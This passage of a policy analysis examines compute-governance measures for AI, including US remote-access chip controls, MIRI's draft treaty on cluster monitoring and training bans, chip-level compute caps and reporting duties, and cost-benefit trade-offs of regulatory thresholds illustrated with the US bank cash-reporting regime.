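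The older count was also easier to check, since it came mostly from sales records. But it included little information about who eventually used the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) criticised the Diffusion Rule as complex and partly impractical. Sellers may well make the same complaint about having to investigate their customers' customers.

The new rule keeps a blanket licence requirement for a few countries. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the quantity or use, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for approved companies. In the first five countries, suppliers don't need a licence for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if they report each transaction.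 The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says these monthly reports must include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

### How much difference could it make?

ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark and estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing, and a third of the computing that Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier computing by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. If the effect stays proportional, stopping half the rentals would delay it by five or six months.

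ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative. Its model counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000 and doesn't measure the capability of the resulting AI. Chinese developers could partly make up for lost chips by copying methods or outputs from American AI models, so the delay in capability would probably be shorter than the delay in chips.

Most of this computing is far above the limit. Three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas capacity that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. In early November, before BIS released the rule, the US company Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns. A limit ten times as high would still have covered that lease while leaving out many smaller customers.

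The low limit makes it harder to split a rental among data centres. To rent 100,000 H100s without crossing it, a company would need more than 130 unlinked data centres. With a limit ten times as high, it would need only 14. The low limit therefore seems reasonable if BIS expects customers to split their rentals, but it means asking many more small data centres and their customers for information.

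BIS expects the rule to produce only about 100 more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. It expected 1,000 a year when it ended the special export privileges of three chip companies in China in 2025 (PRIA, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, 2025). An estimate of 100 looks low if it includes shipments to the five countries. The estimate also leaves out most of the paperwork, because sellers have to collect information about data centres' customers even when nobody applies for a licence.

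A small number of applications can still involve many chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences covering 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much computing as China's entire rented supply. A few approvals under the new rule could therefore cancel much of its effect, while a slow review could hold up harmless rentals for months.

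#### Doubts about authority and enforcement

A company that loses a rental contract might challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale questions whether the law lets BIS regulate the service of providing access to chips as well as the export of chips. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS's position is stronger when someone ships new chips to a data centre than when a foreign operator rents out chips it already has, because only the first is an export in the ordinary sense.

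The government also seems divided about the rule. BIS's announcement described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will do so firmly.

Foreign intermediaries may be a harder problem. A Chinese company can rent capacity through a business with owners in another country, and that business may give the data centre's operator false answers. ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed, a company under US criminal investigation that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. Chips at a site of that size are easy to count, but investigators also have to find out who is using them, often from ownership records in several countries.

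BIS can pressure foreign data centres even where its inspectors have little access, because those data centres need a steady supply of American chips. ChinaTalk expects existing providers that don't get a licence to face restrictions on future exports. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it needs and can rent them to Chinese customers until they wear out.

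## How much would an international limit on training have to monitor?

An international ban on very large training runs would probably require governments to monitor nearly every sizeable group of AI chips, including those that only run chatbots. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, wrote a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they believe it could cause human extinction.

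The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, even though 17 H100s would need almost five years to exceed that limit.

### What the draft covers

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in all other countries. The two governments would initially form an Executive Council, and a technical body under their control would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each threshold at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

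| Activity | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 18 days |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 6 months |
| Running existing models | Allowed, but on monitored chips if there are more than 16 H100-equivalents | Not applicable |

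The ban's compute threshold is low by current standards. Meta used 38 times that much compute to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can reliably predict how much training would make a model dangerous, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

The separate limit on post-training mainly concerns models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using these models, but they might be able to stop large improvements to them. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

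For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government would have to send the technical body a compute estimate and give its staff supervised access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing and check that the run used only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

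The small training job described earlier, at 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, would need this approval. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

#### The limit on chips

The draft calls any group of chips above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents a "covered chip cluster". Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and register the chips' locations and serial numbers. They would need approval to move a chip and could destroy one only under inspectors' supervision.

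Chips count together if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work on the same job. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each are a covered cluster if they are in one building. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so it could apply even if a different company owned each server.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since many companies already rent cloud computing.

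### Why the monitored group is so much larger

At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a developer needs about 325 H100s to perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. But if governments monitored only clusters of that size, the owner of 300 chips could break the ban in just over three months without being inspected. The lower monitoring limit makes an unmonitored run too slow to be practical.

Scher and colleagues calculate more cautiously, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and find that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. They consider two years "somewhat impractical", but it leaves less room for error than the five years in the table.

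The agreement also needs the complete accounting described earlier, so monitoring has to include chips that only run existing models. Inspectors would even have to check large machines used for purposes other than AI, if those machines could train AI.

The draft puts the burden of proof on the owner. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about what a cluster is doing, the owner has to switch it off, and inspectors have to confirm that it stays off. A data centre that had never trained a model could therefore be closed because the body was unsure how it was being used, whereas uncertainty usually helps the developer under the EU and California laws.

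Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the factory to their installation in a data centre, and any factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making them. This is relatively practical because a few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips. Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder, but tracking only new chips wouldn't be enough. A secret project could use existing chips if it had enough of them, even if they were a small share of the world's supply.

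Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one to be quite difficult below 100. They acknowledge that a limit of 16 chips would be challenging to enforce, but say the technical body might have to lower it to eight. The US limit on remote access is roughly 758 H100s, about 47 times the 16-chip limit, and applies only to certain foreign companies.

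### What small clusters could still do

An owner of 16 H100s could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in 18 days. The run would legally require approval, but nobody would be monitoring the chips, so the rule would depend on the owner's honesty or on someone reporting the run. In a year, the same chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, 20 times the threshold.

Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. The limit on post-training is a bigger problem. On their assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, an unmonitored owner of 16 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in 73 days, enough to break the ban on improving existing models. Breaking the ban on new models would take two years. The size of the largest open models offers some protection. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts their weights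 at about 1 terabyte, which would leave little of the 16 chips' 1.28 terabytes of memory for the rest of training.

#### Many small clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a paper on MIRI's website, warns that developers could spread a frontier-scale run over many clusters, each too small to require registration. The draft already banned this, since chips working on the same job count as one cluster. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to tell that it belonged to a larger group.

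MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) widens the definition of a covered cluster by adding a limit on memory. A cluster now counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, even if its chips are slower. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires the developer to use five times as many sites.

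MIRI says the change closes the loophole, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might well pay twice as much. The estimate also comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. The larger number of sites is probably more useful than the extra cost, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places, and any technician could tell a foreign government. MIRI also relies on the initial search for chips and on short-notice inspections.

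The new limit also covers a larger number of innocent owners. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Under the old definition, a laboratory could keep 16 H200s without registering them, but now it can keep only nine.

If this weren't enough, Barnett suggests that governments could lower the limit on cluster size again or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. The second option would extend monitoring from owners of AI chips to the networks everyone uses, and Barnett notes that a skilled developer might still avoid detection.

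### Limits inside the chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would rely more on the chips themselves. Each chip would count its operations and stop when it reached a limit. The framework also includes an international register of advanced chips, identity checks on cloud customers, and controls on exports and production.

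In the version that could be ready soonest, an authority would give each chip a licence for a fixed number of operations. When the chip had used them up, it would shut down or slow sharply until the owner got a new licence. This works without an internet connection. The authority could renew licences automatically in normal times and refuse to renew them during a pause.

But a simple counter would count inference as well as training. The inference service described earlier, with 16,384 H100s, would use up its licences without training anything. Its owner would have to keep renewing them, and a government that refused all renewals would shut down the chatbot as well as any secret training. The authority could treat inference and training differently only if it knew what the chips were doing.

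A more advanced version would come much closer to a limit on individual models. Secure processors like those described earlier would attach a "receipt" to the results of each calculation, and the receipts would add up to the number of operations that went into a set of weights. An honest developer could then show that total without an inspector studying every chatbot conversation, but the chips running the chatbot would still need secure processors. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this version to need several years of research and warn that a developer might evade caps on individual chips by splitting a run.

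They don't settle on a threshold, but mention a training ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and a cluster speed of 10^20 FLOP/s as figures that regulatory proposals often use. Governments that watched only clusters above that speed would miss one just below it, which would have about 101,000 H100s and could reach the training ceiling in three days at 40% utilisation. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by setting its cluster limit low enough to fit its ban on training.

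### Reports from the owners of hardware

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would require owners of AI hardware to report the total computation they use for models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train or run at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 1,000 H100s. A university with 24 H100s would normally have nothing to report, but the MIRI draft would require it to put them in a monitored facility.

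The MIRI draft sets thresholds for training, while Aguirre's proposal also has a separate threshold for inference. At 10% utilisation, the service with 16,384 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second, so its owner would have to report it. Reporting inference makes sense because Aguirre also wants a hard cap on how fast AI can run.

Because a report about one model doesn't rule out an unreported one, Aguirre also calls for technical ways to verify the compute totals, and for legal caps backed by security features in the chips. Verification could require much of the monitoring that a narrow reporting duty seems to avoid.

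Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations for a similar reason. Some owners would refuse to take part, and the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Aguirre's reporting duty would be compulsory, but a rival government would still want evidence that the reports were complete. The duty would work better as a domestic rule or an early step towards an agreement than as a way for rivals to verify each other's compliance.

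### Objections to the MIRI draft

#### Ordinary users

Scher and colleagues argue that the chip limit would hardly affect hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so some academic researchers would be near or above the limit.

This reply is less convincing when applied to people who rent chips. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $7,000. A small company could afford one without owning any chips, and if it was outside the United States and China, it would need approval from two foreign governments.

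The inspectors would also see the company's training data, which might include medical records or trade secrets. The draft requires supervised access and a log of who looked at the data, and forbids inspectors from taking copies away. These rules limit leaks, but the company would still have to show its data to outsiders.

#### State secrets

Armies and intelligence agencies own large computers that they don't want foreigners to inspect. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may consider this unfair. Inspectors would also have the least access where a government could most easily hide a training run.

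Barnett expects that some governments may refuse to include military data centres, or may stockpile chips before an agreement starts. Even an honest government would then struggle to convince its rivals that it had no secret project.

The draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. A government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Each country would still use its own intelligence services, and refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious.

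#### Concentration of power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also think shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency could reduce abuse.

The strength of this reply depends largely on whether one expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doesn't would be accepting a large surveillance system to prevent a danger they consider distant or unlikely. The reply also barely addresses the power the two leading governments would have over everyone else. Either could stop a French university's run of 2 × 10^22 operations by withholding approval. The Executive Council might also be able to disable chips remotely, which the draft lists as a possible enforcement method.

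#### Thresholds that have to fall

Scher and colleagues, like Seferis and Fist, use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly reduction. At the slowest of these rates, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers.

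Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could regularly revise the threshold. The panel would use tests of AI abilities to see when developers could achieve the same performance with less compute, and lower the threshold accordingly. This would keep the threshold up to date but would not stop the monitored group from growing.

Scher and colleagues would instead restrict the research that makes lower thresholds necessary. Their draft covers research on more efficient training methods, training across separate sites, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of their jobs, and could place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which makes monitoring them more practical than monitoring everyone with a computer. They say monitoring consumer machines would be morally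 undesirable even if it were possible.

The restrictions would keep down the number of chips that need monitoring by monitoring people as well. Compliance would be hard to verify, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI that needed little computing power. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might not survive the discovery of such an approach.

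Waiting could make the monitoring even broader. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, its drafters didn't think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. Developers have released far more capable models since then, so that judgement may already be out of date. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. If such a model were dangerous to use, governments would have to monitor its use even on clusters far too small to train it.

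## What errors and costs does each scope produce?

A treaty that monitored every group of more than 16 H100s would make a large training run hard to hide, but it would mostly burden owners who would never attempt one. A rule that applied only to jobs proven to cross the threshold would spare those owners but miss some large runs. Which error is worse depends on how rare large runs are, how burdensome the duty is, and how much harm a missed run could do.

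### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a country's data centres run 10,000 workloads in a year, and 10 of them exceed the compute threshold. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of the workloads above the threshold and wrongly flags 1% of those below it.

The test flags 9 of the 10 large workloads and about 100 of the 9,990 small ones, so only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged workloads are above the threshold. Although the test classifies 99% of workloads correctly, most of its flags are false alarms because there are so many small workloads.

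| | Blanket coverage | Per-workload proof |
|---|---|---|
| Large workloads missed | 0 | 1 |
| Small workloads burdened with the duty | 9,990 | About 100 |
| Workloads tested | 0 | 10,000 |

If each test costs $1,000 and the duty costs $10,000 for each workload it covers, blanket coverage costs $100 million. Testing every workload costs $10 million, and applying the duty to the 109 flagged workloads adds about $1.1 million. Blanket coverage is cheaper only if the one missed workload costs society more than about $89 million.

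More generally, blanket coverage is cheaper when:

m × h > (N − F) × d − N × t

Here m is the number of large workloads missed, h the harm from each, N the number of workloads, F the number flagged, d the cost of the duty and t the cost of a test. If the duty costs only $200, the right-hand side is negative, so blanket coverage is cheaper even if the missed workload does no harm. This is because finding out which workloads are exempt would cost more than covering them all.

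| Cost of the duty per workload | Blanket coverage | Testing, before any harm from the missed workload | Blanket coverage is cheaper if the missed workload costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2 million | $10.02 million | Nothing (it is always cheaper) |
| $10,000 | $100 million | $11.1 million | $89 million |
| $1 million | $10 billion | $119 million | $9.9 billion |

A wide scope therefore suits light duties, such as showing proof of identity, while a narrow scope suits heavy ones, such as safety evaluations and outside audits. Having to stop a run may be an even heavier duty.

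The expected harm from a missed workload averages over all possible outcomes, and most large models that escaped a rule would probably do no damage. If a missed model had a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster that the duty would have prevented, the expected loss would be $100 million, and blanket coverage would be better than testing for a duty that costs $10,000. If the chance were 0.5%, testing would be better. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of two, so this calculation can't settle the scope of an expensive duty. It is more useful for cheap duties, where the answer hardly depends on the harm.

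#### Changing the test

"Light" here means inexpensive compared with the test. If a test cost only $10 and worked just as well, testing would cost about $122,000 in total with a $200 duty. Blanket coverage would then be cheaper only if the missed workload cost more than about $1.9 million. A provider can check a bill at very little cost, but can rarely tell from it whether a large customer crossed the threshold.

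The assumed accuracy is also optimistic for customers who try to hide their workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% of disguised jobs in its worst result. If all ten large workloads were disguised that well, the test would miss between five and six of them, and the break-even harm per missed workload would fall from $89 million to about $16 million.

A higher false-positive rate would change the cost less. At 3%, the test would flag 300 small workloads instead of 100, which adds $2 million at $10,000 each. But a regulator would have to investigate 300 innocent customers to find nine large runs. The rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flagged workloads to be large runs.

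#### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example includes the expense of testing but leaves out its intrusiveness. Someone has to examine the activity of all 10,000 workloads to decide which 109 get the duty. An identity check on every customer could easily be less intrusive than a narrow duty that depends on readings from every customer's chips.

Developers would also react to the rule. A developer that expected a 90% chance of detection might not try to hide a run, and the test would then miss fewer than one in ten runs above the threshold. Another might split its run into parts that each fall below the threshold, so the test could classify every part correctly and still miss that the whole run crossed it. Covering every workload would at least produce a record of each part, though someone would have to add up the records.

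The zero for blanket coverage in the first table holds only if everyone complies and the duty does some good by itself. But if 10,000 customers prove their identities, the regulator still doesn't know which of them trained the ten large models.

### How many models would a heavy duty cover?

The heaviest duties in existing laws apply to developers of models above 10^25 or 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed these thresholds by the end of 2028.

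They first projected the world's total AI computing, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth and the 6.3-fold annual growth they found in training compute between 2017 and 2023. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in earlier years. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

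| Training compute | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

In the median forecast, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP will rise each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. When the forecast was written in April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

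Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they had used data from the same years to build the method. The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty, since the database behind them contains only notable models and misses others.

These totals are also not an exact count of the models the EU act covers. The real number could be lower because some developers will never offer their models in Europe, or higher because companies that modify someone else's model can become providers too.

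Even the highest forecast, 306 models, is tiny compared with the number of jobs running on AI chips. If the full set of duties cost $1 million per model, an invented figure, developers would pay $48 million for the 48 new models of 2028. The growth may burden the regulator more, because it would have to read 48 sets of safety documents a year and decide on any claims that a model is an exception. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could lighten the duties for less risky models or remove some models from the rules.

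A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the number of covered models steady. If a rule covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, it would catch a median of 14–16 models a year through 2028. But a developer may not know how large the largest run was, because competitors often keep that secret. The rule could also exempt a model released a few years after 2025 that was no safer than an equivalent it had counted as dangerous in 2025. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier.

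### Checking every foreign cloud customer

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule. US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, such as servers and storage, would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little those customers rented. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

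The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that checking one new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Each company would also spend 80 hours, or $9,440, designing its checking programme, and between $4,872 and $13,208 on each update. The department estimated the total for all companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

The top of that range is more than 600 times the bottom, mostly because the Department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate counts 25 large providers. The high one adds all 1,812 American telecom resellers, although the Department thought most of them didn't resell cloud computing.

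The cost per customer is much less uncertain. The low estimate assumes that 20 companies have to build a programme and each opens 100 new accounts a year, which gives about $135 per account. The high estimate assumes 1,837 companies and 1,000 accounts each, which gives about $93. Either would count as a light duty in the worked example.

These account numbers look far too small for the biggest cloud companies, though. A provider with a million new foreign accounts would spend $39 million a year on the checks alone. Small companies would pay more per account, because much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of customers. In the high estimate, updating the programmes costs slightly more than checking the customers. A reseller with ten new foreign accounts could pay almost $40,000 a year for updates, or about $4,000 per account. The Department considered exempting small companies but decided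 against it, because attackers could then use those companies.

The estimate for reports on AI training is harder to believe. The Department expected each report to take about 20 minutes on average. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but it leaves out most of the work, because cloud providers usually can't tell how large a customer's training run is. The proposal combined a cheap identity check on every customer with a report that required knowing what a particular customer was doing, and the Department costed them as similar tasks.

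#### Objections and present status

Industry objected to the proposal's breadth. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a summary by Slack, Duffy and colleagues for the law firm Fenwick, called the definition of covered services expansive. The definition included content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, and services that translate website names into numerical addresses. Nobody can train a large model on the latter, but the proposal covered both because its original purpose was to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind American infrastructure.

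The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the proposed rule's effects on companies and on users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. It also thought the rule would harm national security. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but said the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective.

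Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were more favourable, calling identity checks an important step despite their limits. But they wanted Commerce to explain the proposed reporting requirement for AI training more clearly, and to delay it until allied countries had agreed to similar rules. Waiting for allies makes sense, because without similar rules elsewhere, a foreign developer could hide a training run from the US government by renting chips from a European provider.

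Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that the proposal carried out two executive orders. The identity checks come from a January 2021 order. The duties concerning resellers and AI training come from President Biden's October 2023 order, which has since been revoked, so the part about AI has lost its original basis.

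### Fifty years of cash reports

American banks have worked under a reporting threshold since 1972, and the government publishes figures on the results. A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if it suspects nothing. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which lets police and other agencies search them.

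#### Many reports, few readers

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If each cost $39, Commerce's figure for checking a cloud customer, the total would be about $840 million a year. The real cost may be quite different, because banks automate part of the work and some reports are much more complicated.

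Agencies read very few currency transaction reports. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that law enforcement opened about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from 2014–2023 through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies download the reports into their own systems, and the 5.4% excludes reports opened there. Even when the audit included several of those systems, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023.

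According to FinCEN, 66.8% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, opened in 2025 had a main subject who appeared in at least one cash report. But only 11.7% of investigations began with any kind of bank filing, and 9.2% of those began with a cash report, so cash reports started about 1% of all investigations.

Banks also file suspicious activity reports, which depend on their judgement about a particular customer. They filed 4.8 million in 2025, less than a quarter of the number of cash reports, but these started almost ten times as many tax investigations. A suspicious activity report was about 43 times as likely as a cash report to start one.

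The cash reports are more useful for looking up people investigators already suspect. GAO found that nearly all the agencies with direct access used the reports and thought them important. But the 66.8% figure doesn't show how much the reports helped, because shops and restaurants that handle a lot of cash appear in them even if they have done nothing wrong.

A register of everyone who rents AI chips would probably work similarly. It would seldom reveal a secret training run, but a regulator with a tip from a whistleblower could look up which companies had rented enough chips to do it.

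#### Why banks don't use the exemptions

Banks are allowed to stop reporting some low-risk customers, such as companies listed on a stock exchange. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. This is a real case of the $200 duty in the worked example. A company that would benefit from a narrower rule may still prefer blanket coverage if it would otherwise have to prove which customers are exempt, one by one.

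One type of exemption creates a problem that closely resembles one with AI chips. A business that isn't listed on an exchange can qualify only if no more than half its revenue comes from certain activities, such as gambling or transferring money. If a petrol station also transfers money for customers, the bank has to work out how much of the station's income comes from that. Banks find this difficult or slow, even though revenue is easier to check than the purpose of a computing job.

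#### A $10,000 threshold that starts at $500

Customers soon learned to split large deposits into small ones. In 1987 the Treasury responded by making banks add up a customer's cash transactions for the day across branches. Many banks told GAO that this is one of the hardest parts of the system, partly because the person who brings in the cash may not be the account holder.

Some banks now collect information on cash transactions well below the legal threshold of $10,000 so that they can add them together. One large bank starts at $500, and others collect it for every cash transaction. Three large banks interpret the same rules differently and collect nothing below $10,000. A training compute threshold with a rule against splitting jobs would create the same pressure to record small ones. A cloud company unsure how to interpret the rule might well record all of them.

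The form has also grown, to 57 fields, some of them optional. Banks fill in the customer's gender on 77% of reports, although GAO estimates that about 60% of agencies rarely or never use that information. A light duty can become heavier even if the threshold stays the same.

#### The cost of leaving a threshold alone

The $10,000 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if the government had adjusted it for inflation since 1972. GAO calculates that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

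Raising the threshold would also lose some useful reports. According to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, almost half of the tax investigations opened in 2025 had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. The median amounts in the reports that investigators used were about $12,000 to $12,500. Some of those people may also have had larger reports that would still have been filed under a higher threshold, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

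Compute thresholds become outdated much faster than cash-reporting thresholds. The number of cash reports rose by about 62% between 2002 and 2023. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows about sevenfold in four years.

### How well does compute track danger?

The calculations so far give every crossing of the threshold equal weight. But governments chose training compute because it is a rough sign of what a model can do, and critics argue that it is too rough to be worth measuring exactly.

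#### Capable models below the threshold

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article from spring 2024, argues that capable models end up below compute thresholds because compute is an expense. AI developers want to spend less on it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow, even though some banking laws apply only above a certain size.

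The article's example is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth as many parameters. This is suggestive, but training compute also depends on the amount of text, so the reduction in compute could have been much smaller than 18-fold. Barnett cites yearly reductions in required compute ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. After two years at the slowest rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP run with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still just above the EU threshold. At the fastest rate, the developer would need about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about seven weeks.

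Developers can also avoid a threshold more directly. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model, never offers it in Europe, and uses it to train a smaller model that is nearly as capable but stays below 10^25. The European Commission's guidelines close only part of this gap, because they don't count the compute used to train the teacher.

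Harned also describes researchers who combined six freely available models and beat GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test. No single large training run took place, so a regulator had nothing to compare with a threshold. But the test predicts which answers people will prefer, so its scores are little evidence of whether the combination could help someone make a weapon.

#### Reasoning training and inference

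Developers can improve a model greatly after its first stage of training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP that counted only pre-training would not cover the model. The Commission's method counts both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would cover the model.

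Counting all training would still leave out the computation used for inference, which existing thresholds don't cover. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem if it spends more computation on its answer, so a user with many chips may get more out of a model than its training total would suggest.

#### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what the model can do should then determine which safety measures it needs, and a developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

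Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, argues that if regulators dropped thresholds and looked only at dangerous abilities, somebody would have to test every new model for them. The largest companies could afford that, but many start-ups couldn't, and nearly all the tests would be on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release.

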